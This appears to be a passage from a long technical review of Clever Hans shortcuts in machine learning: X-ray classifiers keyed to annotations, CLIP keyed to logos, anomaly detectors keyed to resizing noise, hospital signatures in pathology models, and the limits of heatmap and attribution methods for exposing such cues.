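The 40% false alarm rate represents about 10 of 25 X-rays. With so few images, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 23% and 59%. The difference between the sources is much more certain. If the source made no difference, the chance that all ten false alarms would fall among those 25 X-rays rather than the other 45 would be about one in 120,000. The overall score of 88.6% did not reveal this difference because nearly two thirds of the negative test images came from the source with no false alarms.

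BiLRP pointed to text-like annotations as a cause. When PubMedCLIP rated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar, the similarity came from annotations that appeared on both. The high score was appropriate because both patients had the disease, but it depended little on their lungs. Unlike the comparison in the table, this explanation did not require knowing where the X-rays came from.

The classifier was a support vector machine, and its formula shows how it takes over such a flaw. Its score for a new X-ray $x$ is a weighted sum of the similarity scores between $x$ and the training X-rays $x_i$:

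$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s(x, x_i) + \theta$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive for training X-rays with COVID-19 and negative or zero for the others, and $\theta$ is a constant. If the similarities depend on annotations, so does the diagnosis. Heatmaps showed that the classifier treated annotations in the upper right corner, where the NIH X-rays have them, as evidence against COVID-19. NIH images made up 94% of the negative training examples. X-rays of healthy patients from the online collection had different annotations, so they had little similarity to most of the negative examples, and the classifier often labeled them as COVID-19.

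This account fits the numbers, but it attributes more of the error to PubMedCLIP than the experiment justifies. The training data tied the disease to the source, as did the data of DeGrave and colleagues, whose networks learned the source without PubMedCLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the annotations from the X-rays or try the same task with another representation. Either test would have shown how many of the ten false alarms were due to the pretrained model.

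### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The preprint makes that comparison for ordinary photographs. Besides CLIP, it covers two models that learn from images without captions. SimCLR takes two random crops of each photograph, changes their colours and blurs them, and learns to give both versions similar representations while keeping the representations of different photographs apart. Barlow Twins also learns from altered crops but uses a different method to stop the network from giving every image the same representation. The fourth model is a supervised baseline with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet's class labels.

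Kauffmann and colleagues used representations from each of three models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, to distinguish eight kinds of truck and, separately, sixteen kinds of fish, all from ImageNet. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. All three models matched photographs of fish by the people holding them, with CLIP responding mostly to faces and the other two mostly to bodies.

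To check for harm, the researchers then pasted the logo into every test photograph of a truck, so that it no longer indicated any particular class. They also tested the fish classifiers separately on photographs with and without people, and reweighted the photographs with people so that no class of fish dominated.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
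|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The result for trucks is convincing. CLIP had the highest accuracy on the original photographs and was the only model that the logo clearly affected. Its accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 more errors on the 400 test images. After the researchers added the logo, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were, as expected, other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

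The fish results are harder to interpret. Every model, including the baseline, did worse on both groups of photographs than on the whole set. If all photographs counted equally, the overall accuracy would have to lie between the accuracies for the two groups, so some of the drop must come from how the researchers selected and weighted the images. Comparing the last two columns with each other makes more sense. Barlow Twins was 5.5 points worse when people were present, but SimCLR did equally well either way, and CLIP did slightly better with people present.

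When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, more than 70% of their errors were one of the six fish that people most often pose with, such as tench and coho salmon. The supervised model's share was 55.4%. This is some further evidence that the presence of a person probably pushed SimCLR towards those classes, even though its accuracy hardly shows it.

Kauffmann and colleagues go too far when they also describe the three models as unresponsive to fish features. SimCLR got 78.4% right on photographs without people, where guessing among sixteen classes would give about 6%, so its representation must contain a good deal of information about fish or their surroundings. People were more prominent in the similarity scores, but the classifier could still use this other information.

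### A defect detector that needed noise

Factories have few photographs of defective products, and new defects may look different from those in the photographs. An anomaly detector therefore learns only from defect-free examples and gives a high score to anything unlike them. MVTec AD, a standard dataset for testing such detectors, contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied D2Neighbors, the simple detector whose distances they divided by frequency. Its score for a new photograph $x$ depends on the stored faultless photographs $u_1, \dots, u_N$:

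$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2} \right)$$

The term $\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two photographs' pixels. A large distance makes the exponential almost zero, so the nearest stored photographs largely determine the score. The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly they dominate. If the score exceeds a threshold, the product counts as defective.

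This crude method had an F1 score above 0.9 for five categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood). The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of defects the detector finds, and its maximum is 1. The researchers examined these categories because the scores were surprisingly good.

In the heatmaps, most of the relevance lay on the defects, but a noticeable part lay on the background. A virtual layer, which sorts relevance by how fine the pattern is, showed that the background's share came mainly from high-frequency details, such as specks on the pills, the grain of the wood and single bristles of the toothbrushes. Much of the fine noise arose because the researchers had shrunk the photographs by keeping some pixels and dropping the ones in between, which leaves jagged edges and grain.

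To test whether this mattered, they left the stored photographs unchanged and shrank the new ones with a better method, which blends neighbouring pixels. The new photographs looked cleaner, but the average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 in the preprint. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

Cleaner photographs can hide a defect when the anomaly score is the sum of squared pixel differences from the nearest stored photograph. Suppose a scratch changes 60 of the 50,176 pixels in a black-and-white photograph by 0.5. This adds 60 × 0.25 = 15 to the score. Suppose also that grain makes every pixel differ by 0.02 from the stored photograph, which adds about 20. A faultless product then scores 20 and a scratched one 35, and a threshold of 27.5 separates them. Better resizing removes the grain from the new photograph but not from the stored one. If both photographs had contributed equally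 to the grain's total, the grain now adds only 10. The scratched product scores 25, below the threshold, and passes inspection.

The same calculation shows why the choice of distance matters. If the detector adds up plain differences instead of squares, the scratch contributes 30 and the grain about 1,000. With fourth powers, the scratch contributes 3.75 and the grain less than 0.01. Kauffmann and colleagues tried all three versions. They also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches using a pretrained network, and repeated every test with a blur filter before the detector.

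| Detector | Original resizing | Better resizing | Original, with blur | Better, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The order is as expected, although fourth powers helped less than calculated, presumably because real noise includes some large differences. The effect also varied a lot between categories, which the averages don't show. With squares, the F1 score for wood fell from 0.93 to 0.67, but the score for pills hardly changed. PatchCore's largest drop was on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64, despite its pretrained network.

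This is a looser kind of Clever Hans effect than the horse tag. Photographs of faultless products had grain too, so the detector could not identify defective products from grain alone. Grain only raised the scores of defective products enough to cross a threshold chosen for grainy images. In the rough calculation, a new threshold of 17.5 would solve the problem, and resetting the threshold might also recover some of the real loss. But a factory that installs better image software has little reason to expect more missed defects, so it may not think to reset the threshold.

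### Repairing the model that others build on

PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The summary calls widely used pretrained models a "single point of failure" because the same flaw can reach every downstream model. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore argue for repairing the pretrained model itself. Repairs to downstream models must be repeated for each new task, and a known flaw can persist for a long time because retraining a large model is expensive.

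For CLIP, the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing one map raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 85%. With twenty maps removed, accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets, so some of those maps were useful for classification.

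Adding a blur filter to the anomaly detectors almost eliminated the effect of the resizing method, as the table of F1 scores shows. The filter blurs each photograph over a window of 11 by 11 pixels, both when the detector stores its examples and when it inspects new products. It also improved PatchCore's result on the original images, perhaps because the pretrained network handles smooth images better.

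Both repairs take little effort, and the specific improvements they produced are good evidence that text and fine noise caused the fault. But the researchers tested each repair only on tasks where they had already found the fault. A version of CLIP that ignores text would be a poor choice for sorting road signs or scanned letters. A blur filter suits a factory whose defects are dents and stains, but it might remove hairline cracks along with the noise. Because a pretrained model is used for many tasks, a repair made for one can worsen its performance on another. The preprint reports no such repair for the X-ray classifier.

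### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The examples with photographs of trucks and fish used models from around 2020. Much of the newer evidence comes from pathology, where researchers have pretrained models on millions of microscope images of tissue. Each laboratory slices, stains and scans tissue a little differently. These differences have no medical meaning, but they leave recognizable patterns in the images.

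de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five organs and five medical centres. For each image, they took the 50 others with the most similar representations. They then counted how many of these neighbours showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, and divided the first total by the second. A result above 1 means that cancer type shaped the neighbourhoods more than the centre did. Only one model, Virchow2, was above 1, with a value of 1.2. A newer version was not always better, since Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and its predecessor 0.84.

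They also examined the errors of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the most common class among its neighbours. When the classifier got the cancer type wrong with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, extended this work to 20 models and about 100,000 images from 34 medical centres. All 20 models had robustness problems. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a downstream model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

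A count of neighbours does not show how near they are, and it says nothing about single images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore measured distances for each image separately. Let $d_{\text{tissue}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest images that show the same kind of tissue but come from another hospital, and let $d_{\text{hospital}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest images from the same hospital that show a different kind. The margin is

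$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

Distances of 0.3 and 0.2 give a margin of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the kind of tissue matters more than the hospital, while distances of 0.14 and 0.36 give a margin of −0.44, so the hospital matters more. These are the margins of a typical image in the best and worst of the 20 models tested on Camelyon, a collection of images of healthy tissue and tumours. The table shows five of those models and DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

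| Model | Tumour or healthy, accuracy | Hospital, accuracy | Median margin | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

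CONCH and Hibou-L recognised tumours equally well, yet they are at opposite ends of the scale. Even for the best models, the hospital mattered more than the tissue in some images.

A hospital signature in a representation leads to a Clever Hans effect only if a downstream model relies on it, which can happen if, for instance, most of the tumour images came from one hospital. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis coincided more and more closely, and measuring how much performance fell. Models with higher margins lost less performance. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 in three collections when the test images came from hospitals in the training data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from other sources. The margin is therefore a useful warning before anyone trains a downstream model, but it requires knowing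 which hospital each image came from, so it cannot be used to detect a cue that nobody has recorded.

Other tests had more favourable results. On the two other collections that Grisi and colleagues used, the typical image had a positive margin in almost every model. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) altered images in eleven realistic ways and found that twelve pathology models were consistently more robust than older convolutional networks. The largest models were no better than mid-sized ones, however. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that models such as UNI-v2 and Virchow performed well across different stains and scanners on soft-tissue tumours, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

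These findings are compatible with the worrying ones because a classifier can ignore a signature that its representation contains. It is more likely to do so if the signature does not predict the diagnosis in its training data. Varied staining in the training slides helps for the same reason. The danger is greatest for small medical datasets from one or two hospitals, which are also where people most need a pretrained model.

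Researchers have tried to remove the hospital signature without retraining the large models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) added a small network, called an adapter, that changes the finished representation. A second classifier is trained to predict the hospital from the adapter's output, while the adapter is trained to make that prediction fail. This made the hospital much harder to predict, while accuracy on disease stayed the same or improved. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of many models in which Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and also corrected the representations for differences between centres. The two measures together did not eliminate the loss of performance across hospitals.

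### Whether the method or the data is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these flaws come less from the data than from the way the models learn. If so, collecting more images would not help much, and developers would have to change the training method.

Their reasoning is most persuasive for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Both are trained to match two crops of the same photograph. If a person stands in the middle, most crops contain part of that person, which is enough to match them. The network therefore has little need to learn what kind of fish the person is holding. CLIP is trained to match photographs with captions, and reading printed text and recognising faces help with that.

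The supervised baseline is a weak control. It learned from ImageNet's labels, and both the trucks and the fish came from ImageNet, so it had already been trained on the distinctions in the test. A model trained on labels for furniture or buildings might have ignored the fish as well. CLIP differs from the other models in both its images, which came from the web, and its training signal, which came from captions, so the comparison cannot show which difference made it sensitive to logos. The logo could mislead a classifier only because it appeared on ImageNet's garbage trucks, and Kauffmann and colleagues mention earlier work that found supervised models relying on it too.

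D2Neighbors is the clearest case in their favour. Its formula gives the same weight to a difference anywhere in the image, so it does not learn which pixels matter. More photographs would not change that, although the noise came from the resizing.

Evidence from other models suggests a larger role for the training data. Among the image-text models that Sarridis and colleagues tested, those trained on carefully filtered data did better than otherwise matched models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites an evaluation by Kömen and colleagues in which the robustness of pathology models correlated with the size of their training data, with a coefficient of 0.692. Most of the models that Grisi and colleagues tested learned by closely related methods, yet their margins ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive. DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary photographs, still revealed the hospital with 91.2%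 accuracy, so even a general-purpose network can pick up the hospital's signature in the images.

Learning from captions made CLIP sensitive to printed text, but BIFOLD lists pathology models that combine images with text reports among the most robust. A likely reason is that pathology reports describe the tissue and rarely the stain, while web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. If so, whether this kind of training favours the relevant feature depends on what people wrote. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it. A proper test would train models with several methods on the same images, once with the artefacts and once without.

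## How far the explanations can be trusted, and how to test them

A heatmap can look right and still be wrong. If it highlights the horse, the model may be relying on the horse, or the heatmap method may just be highlighting the outlines of whatever is in the picture.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods by destroying what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down. After each step, they made new heatmaps for the same photographs. A method that explains the network should give a different result once the weights are random.

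When the network's weights were randomized, the heatmaps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last filter layer. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which is like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back, did not change even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

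In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken the heatmap for a sensible explanation.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several randomization steps, but the signs of the relevance scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. If the background pixels are zero, they get no relevance in any network, so the object stands out. This matters for LRP because its basic rule is the same as gradient times input in a network without biases.

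*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), one of several replies to *Sanity Checks*, argues that the outcome depends on the task. The paper used images containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those for a random network, so it passed the check.

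Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Several of them had helped to develop LRP. They proved that random noise gets a nearly perfect score on the usual similarity measure, because noise doesn't correlate with anything. A method that returned only noise would therefore rank highly, and gradients in deep networks resemble noise.

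They also showed that a network with random upper layers is not completely random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so a good heatmap should have stayed similar too.

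This is a convincing argument against using the test to rank explanations. But a heatmap that stays the same when every layer is random still fails, because no trained lower layers are left to explain the similarity. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check of whether an explanation depends on the weights at all. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a convincing heatmap from someone with an interest in the result deserves extra checking.

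### Deleting the relevant pixels

Most tests of faithfulness compare a heatmap with the network's behaviour. In a *deletion test*, researchers delete pixels from most to least relevant, run the network after each step and record the score. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

In the small network used to explain LRP, the watermark contributes 4 to the output of 5 and the shape contributes 1. Deleting the watermark first gives scores of 5, 1 and 0, while deleting the shape first gives 5, 4 and 0. When the score is plotted against the fraction of features deleted, the area under the curve is 1.75 for the first order and 3.25 for the second. The smaller area indicates the better ranking. An *insertion test* starts from an empty image and adds the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests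 into one number by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

In their own test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the patches each method rated most relevant with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients at finding the patches that mattered. The two kinds of test thus rank the methods in almost opposite order.

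Deletion tests can also mislead, because a photograph full of grey holes looks like nothing in the training data. The score may fall because the network has lost important information or because the image is unfamiliar. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) discusses this problem and cites an experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the value used to fill the holes.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the network on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained network may use features that the original ignored. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class, since a horse-shaped hole still indicates a horse. ROAD therefore fills the holes with values estimated from the rest of the image, and does not retrain the network. The paper's own method generates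 a new input without the deleted content and compares the result with deleting the same amount at random.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) points out that a deletion score can also depend on how strongly the model detected the pedestrian to begin with. If a score of 0.9 falls steadily to zero, the area under the curve is 0.45. If a score of 0.5 does the same, the area is 0.25, so the explanation of the weaker detection looks more faithful only because its score started lower. The paper therefore compares only detections of similar strength.

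Even a perfect deletion test would leave some disagreement about what to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes between removing the top features to see how far the score drops and keeping only those features to see how much of the score remains. Occlusion missed the watermark in a network where either the watermark or the shape was enough on its own. A heatmap that highlights the watermark would fail the removal test for that network, but it would pass the other test because keeping only the watermark would have preserved the whole score.

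### What a relevance score cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot reliably show how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Their theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its relevance scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference inputs. A method is linear if each feature's relevance depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values) have both properties.

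A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Let $t$ be the strength of a watermark, with $t = 1$ in the photograph and $t = 0$ in the reference image. Any complete method must then give the watermark a relevance of $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose the scores of three models change in straight lines between these points:

| Model | Score at $t=0$ | Score at $t=0.5$ | Score at $t=1$ | Relevance | If the watermark fades slightly |
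|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Score stays the same |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | Score falls |
| Falls, then rises | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Score falls fastest |

The same relevance can go with different behaviour, and a relevance of zero can go with the strongest response. The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user tries to decide from the relevance score whether a model responds to a feature. Let the sensitivity be the probability of correctly recognising a model that does, and the specificity the probability of correctly recognising one that does not, both in the worst case. Then

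$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the relevance score is no better than a coin.

Real networks need not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether relevance scores could identify the features to which the networks responded most. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

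These results are less damaging to the search for watermarks than they sound. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature and changed it by at most 10% of its range in the main results and 50% in further checks. Someone who suspects a watermark wants to know what happens when all of it is removed. The theorem does not cover a change all the way to the reference image. In the table, the relevance equals the change in the score when the watermark is completely erased, although this need not hold when features interact.

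The theorem does not apply directly to LRP either. LRP conserves relevance exactly only in networks without biases, and such networks cannot represent all the functions that the proof requires. But the lesson still applies, because a feature's relevance describes how the model reached a score and need not predict how it would score another input.

One can find out how a model responds to another input by running the model on it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a smooth model responds to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark. The test would never raise a false alarm and would miss fewer than one in ten sensitive models. This is a lot of computation for a single photograph, but those error rates are guaranteed.

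*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit. No ranking of features that occur together can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete all at once, where complete means ranking every feature above or below every other. For the two horse classifiers with identical scores, a faithful ranking puts the shape first for one and the watermark first for the other, while a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. One solution is to average over many models and accept ties. The result describes what the data support, but someone about to use one particular model needs the ranking for that model, however unstable it is.

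### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse tag was easy to recognise once someone saw it in a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class each of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

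To check whether a model had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue. A model counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every cue.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. A value of 1 in the table would mean the two were identical.

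| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal heatmap for the normal model than for the faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

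The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
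| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but only lowered the rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the model only when they had been warned about possible cues and saw TCAV scores. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it cannot find a cue that nobody has thought of.

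Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or SpRAy, which sorts large numbers of heatmaps and did find cues that nobody had suspected. Their results are therefore strong evidence against judging a model by a few heatmaps, but weaker evidence against searching systematically. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue and argues that some may.

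*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports that explanations successfully located coughs planted in the training recordings of an emotion classifier, with an AUROC of 0.92. For one recording, the explanation of a model trained on clean recordings mainly highlighted the word "great" and gave the cough only a little relevance. A listener would easily notice a cough in a highlighted passage, whereas a slightly blurred background is harder to notice in an image.

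A heatmap cannot show a cue that is not in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added an artificial patch to some training images and then used Grad-CAM on a misclassified test image without it. The heatmap could not reveal the patch, but tracing the error back to the most influential training images revealed it, because the patch was visible in them.

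Bad explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those shown maps of eye-catching parts of the image, made without using the classifier, did worse than those shown no explanation. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend a type of comparison that can detect such harm, in which everyone gets the same task and model but only a randomly chosen group sees the explanation. Asking people whether they trust the model would not reliably detect it, because a misleading explanation can increase trust.

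*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to do without human inspection. Its method looks for concepts that a network relies on strongly for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased environment. It found examples for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". The method could search far more classes than a person can, but its results depend on a good estimate of what an unbiased environment looks like.

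### Relevance across plausible weights

A pixel can get a high relevance score by accident, because of the particular weights training ended with. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, therefore calculated heatmaps for many plausible versions of the same network. In theory, these versions come from a *Bayesian* network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The researchers used a common approximation, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, to make 100 versions for each ImageNet photograph.

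Each pixel then has 100 relevance scores. Bayesian LRP sorts them and takes a percentile, such as the 5th. If this value is positive, the pixel counted in favour of the class in about 95% of the versions. For a photograph of a castle, ordinary LRP also highlighted a lamppost, but at the 5th percentile only the castle remained highlighted. On 300 ImageNet photographs, deleting pixels in order of their 5th-percentile scores made the model's score for the class fall faster at first than deleting them in order of their ordinary LRP scores, so the 5th-percentile heatmap was better at finding the most important pixels.

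In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the horse tag from PASCAL VOC. In both photographs they show, the tag was still highly relevant at the 5th percentile, so its relevance was not due to one set of weights.

This helps to separate the features a network relies on consistently from noise, but consistency is not evidence that a feature is legitimate. In one of the two photographs, the rider was also relevant with high certainty, but the percentile does not show whether a rider should count as evidence of a horse. The versions are also close variants of one trained network, and a network trained from a new starting point might have learned something else. A low percentile does not rule out reliance on a wrong feature either, since the lamppost may have raised the castle score in the one version that people actually use.

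### Explanations scored by reconstruction

The same question arises for language models, where an explanation can now be a fluent sentence. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced *natural language autoencoders*. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the original numbers. For several Claude models, the recovered numbers captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

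Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score repeats the Clever Hans problem. A good reconstruction, like a correct answer from Hans, does not reveal how the result came about. In their example, a description contains two claims, that an internal state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the state, the second claim does not raise the score by being true, and a false claim with a similar effect on the reconstruction would score just as well.

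Some of the developers' results fit this argument. Removing a true claim about the input text harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text. One would expect this if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

The developers use other tests besides the score. In one case, the descriptions indicated that a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme.

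Šekrst and Geld accept such interventions as the right kind of check but doubt that they are enough to support claims about what a model believes. If a state differs between tests and normal use, the model may believe that it is being tested, or the state may only track the artificial wording of test prompts. An intervention could have the same effect in either case. They are right about the score. Their doubt about interventions also applies to images, since changing a feature shows that it matters but does not always show which description of the feature is the relevant one.

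### Changing the cue and running the model again

Pfungst settled the question about the horse by changing the conditions, and the same approach works for models. When a heatmap suggests that a model relies on a particular cue, researchers can insert that cue into images without it or remove it from images that have it. Four simple networks show why both tests are worth doing. Each outputs 1 for "horse" and 0 otherwise.

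| The network answers "horse" if it detects | Watermark added to a photograph without a horse | Watermark removed from a photograph of a horse |
|---|---|---|
| The shape | Stays 0 | Stays 1 |
| The watermark | Changes to 1 | Changes to 0 |
| Either of them | Changes to 1 | Stays 1 |
| Both of them | Stays 0 | Changes to 0 |

Someone who only removed the watermark would wrongly conclude that the network accepting either feature doesn't use it, and someone who only added the watermark would make the same mistake about the network that needs both.

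A change in the answer shows that the edit affected the model. Attributing the change to the cue requires a control, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues exchanged, because any edit can disturb a network. The test should also cover many images, as when Adebayo and colleagues measured how often adding a cue changed the predicted class. Even then, the result applies only to the cue as edited. A model may respond to a crisp pasted tag but not to a faded one, and the test cannot detect reliance on cues that nobody edited.

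Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue without artificially editing images. They can sort the test images of each class by whether they contain the cue, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. *SpurLens* (2025) automates this for models that process both images and text. For each object, it uses a detector to rank images by how clearly they show a possible cue, then compares how often the model recognises the object at the two ends of the ranking. The cue with the largest gap is the most likely to be one the model relies on.

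A gap in accuracy shows that the model does worse on real images without the cue, which is often what a user needs to know. But the groups may differ in other ways that contribute to the gap. Patients with a chest drain have already had treatment, for example, so their lungs may look different too. Balancing the groups helps, but only for differences that were recorded. The groups may also be too small, because images that break the usual pattern are by definition rare, and an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% requires nearly 700 images in each group.

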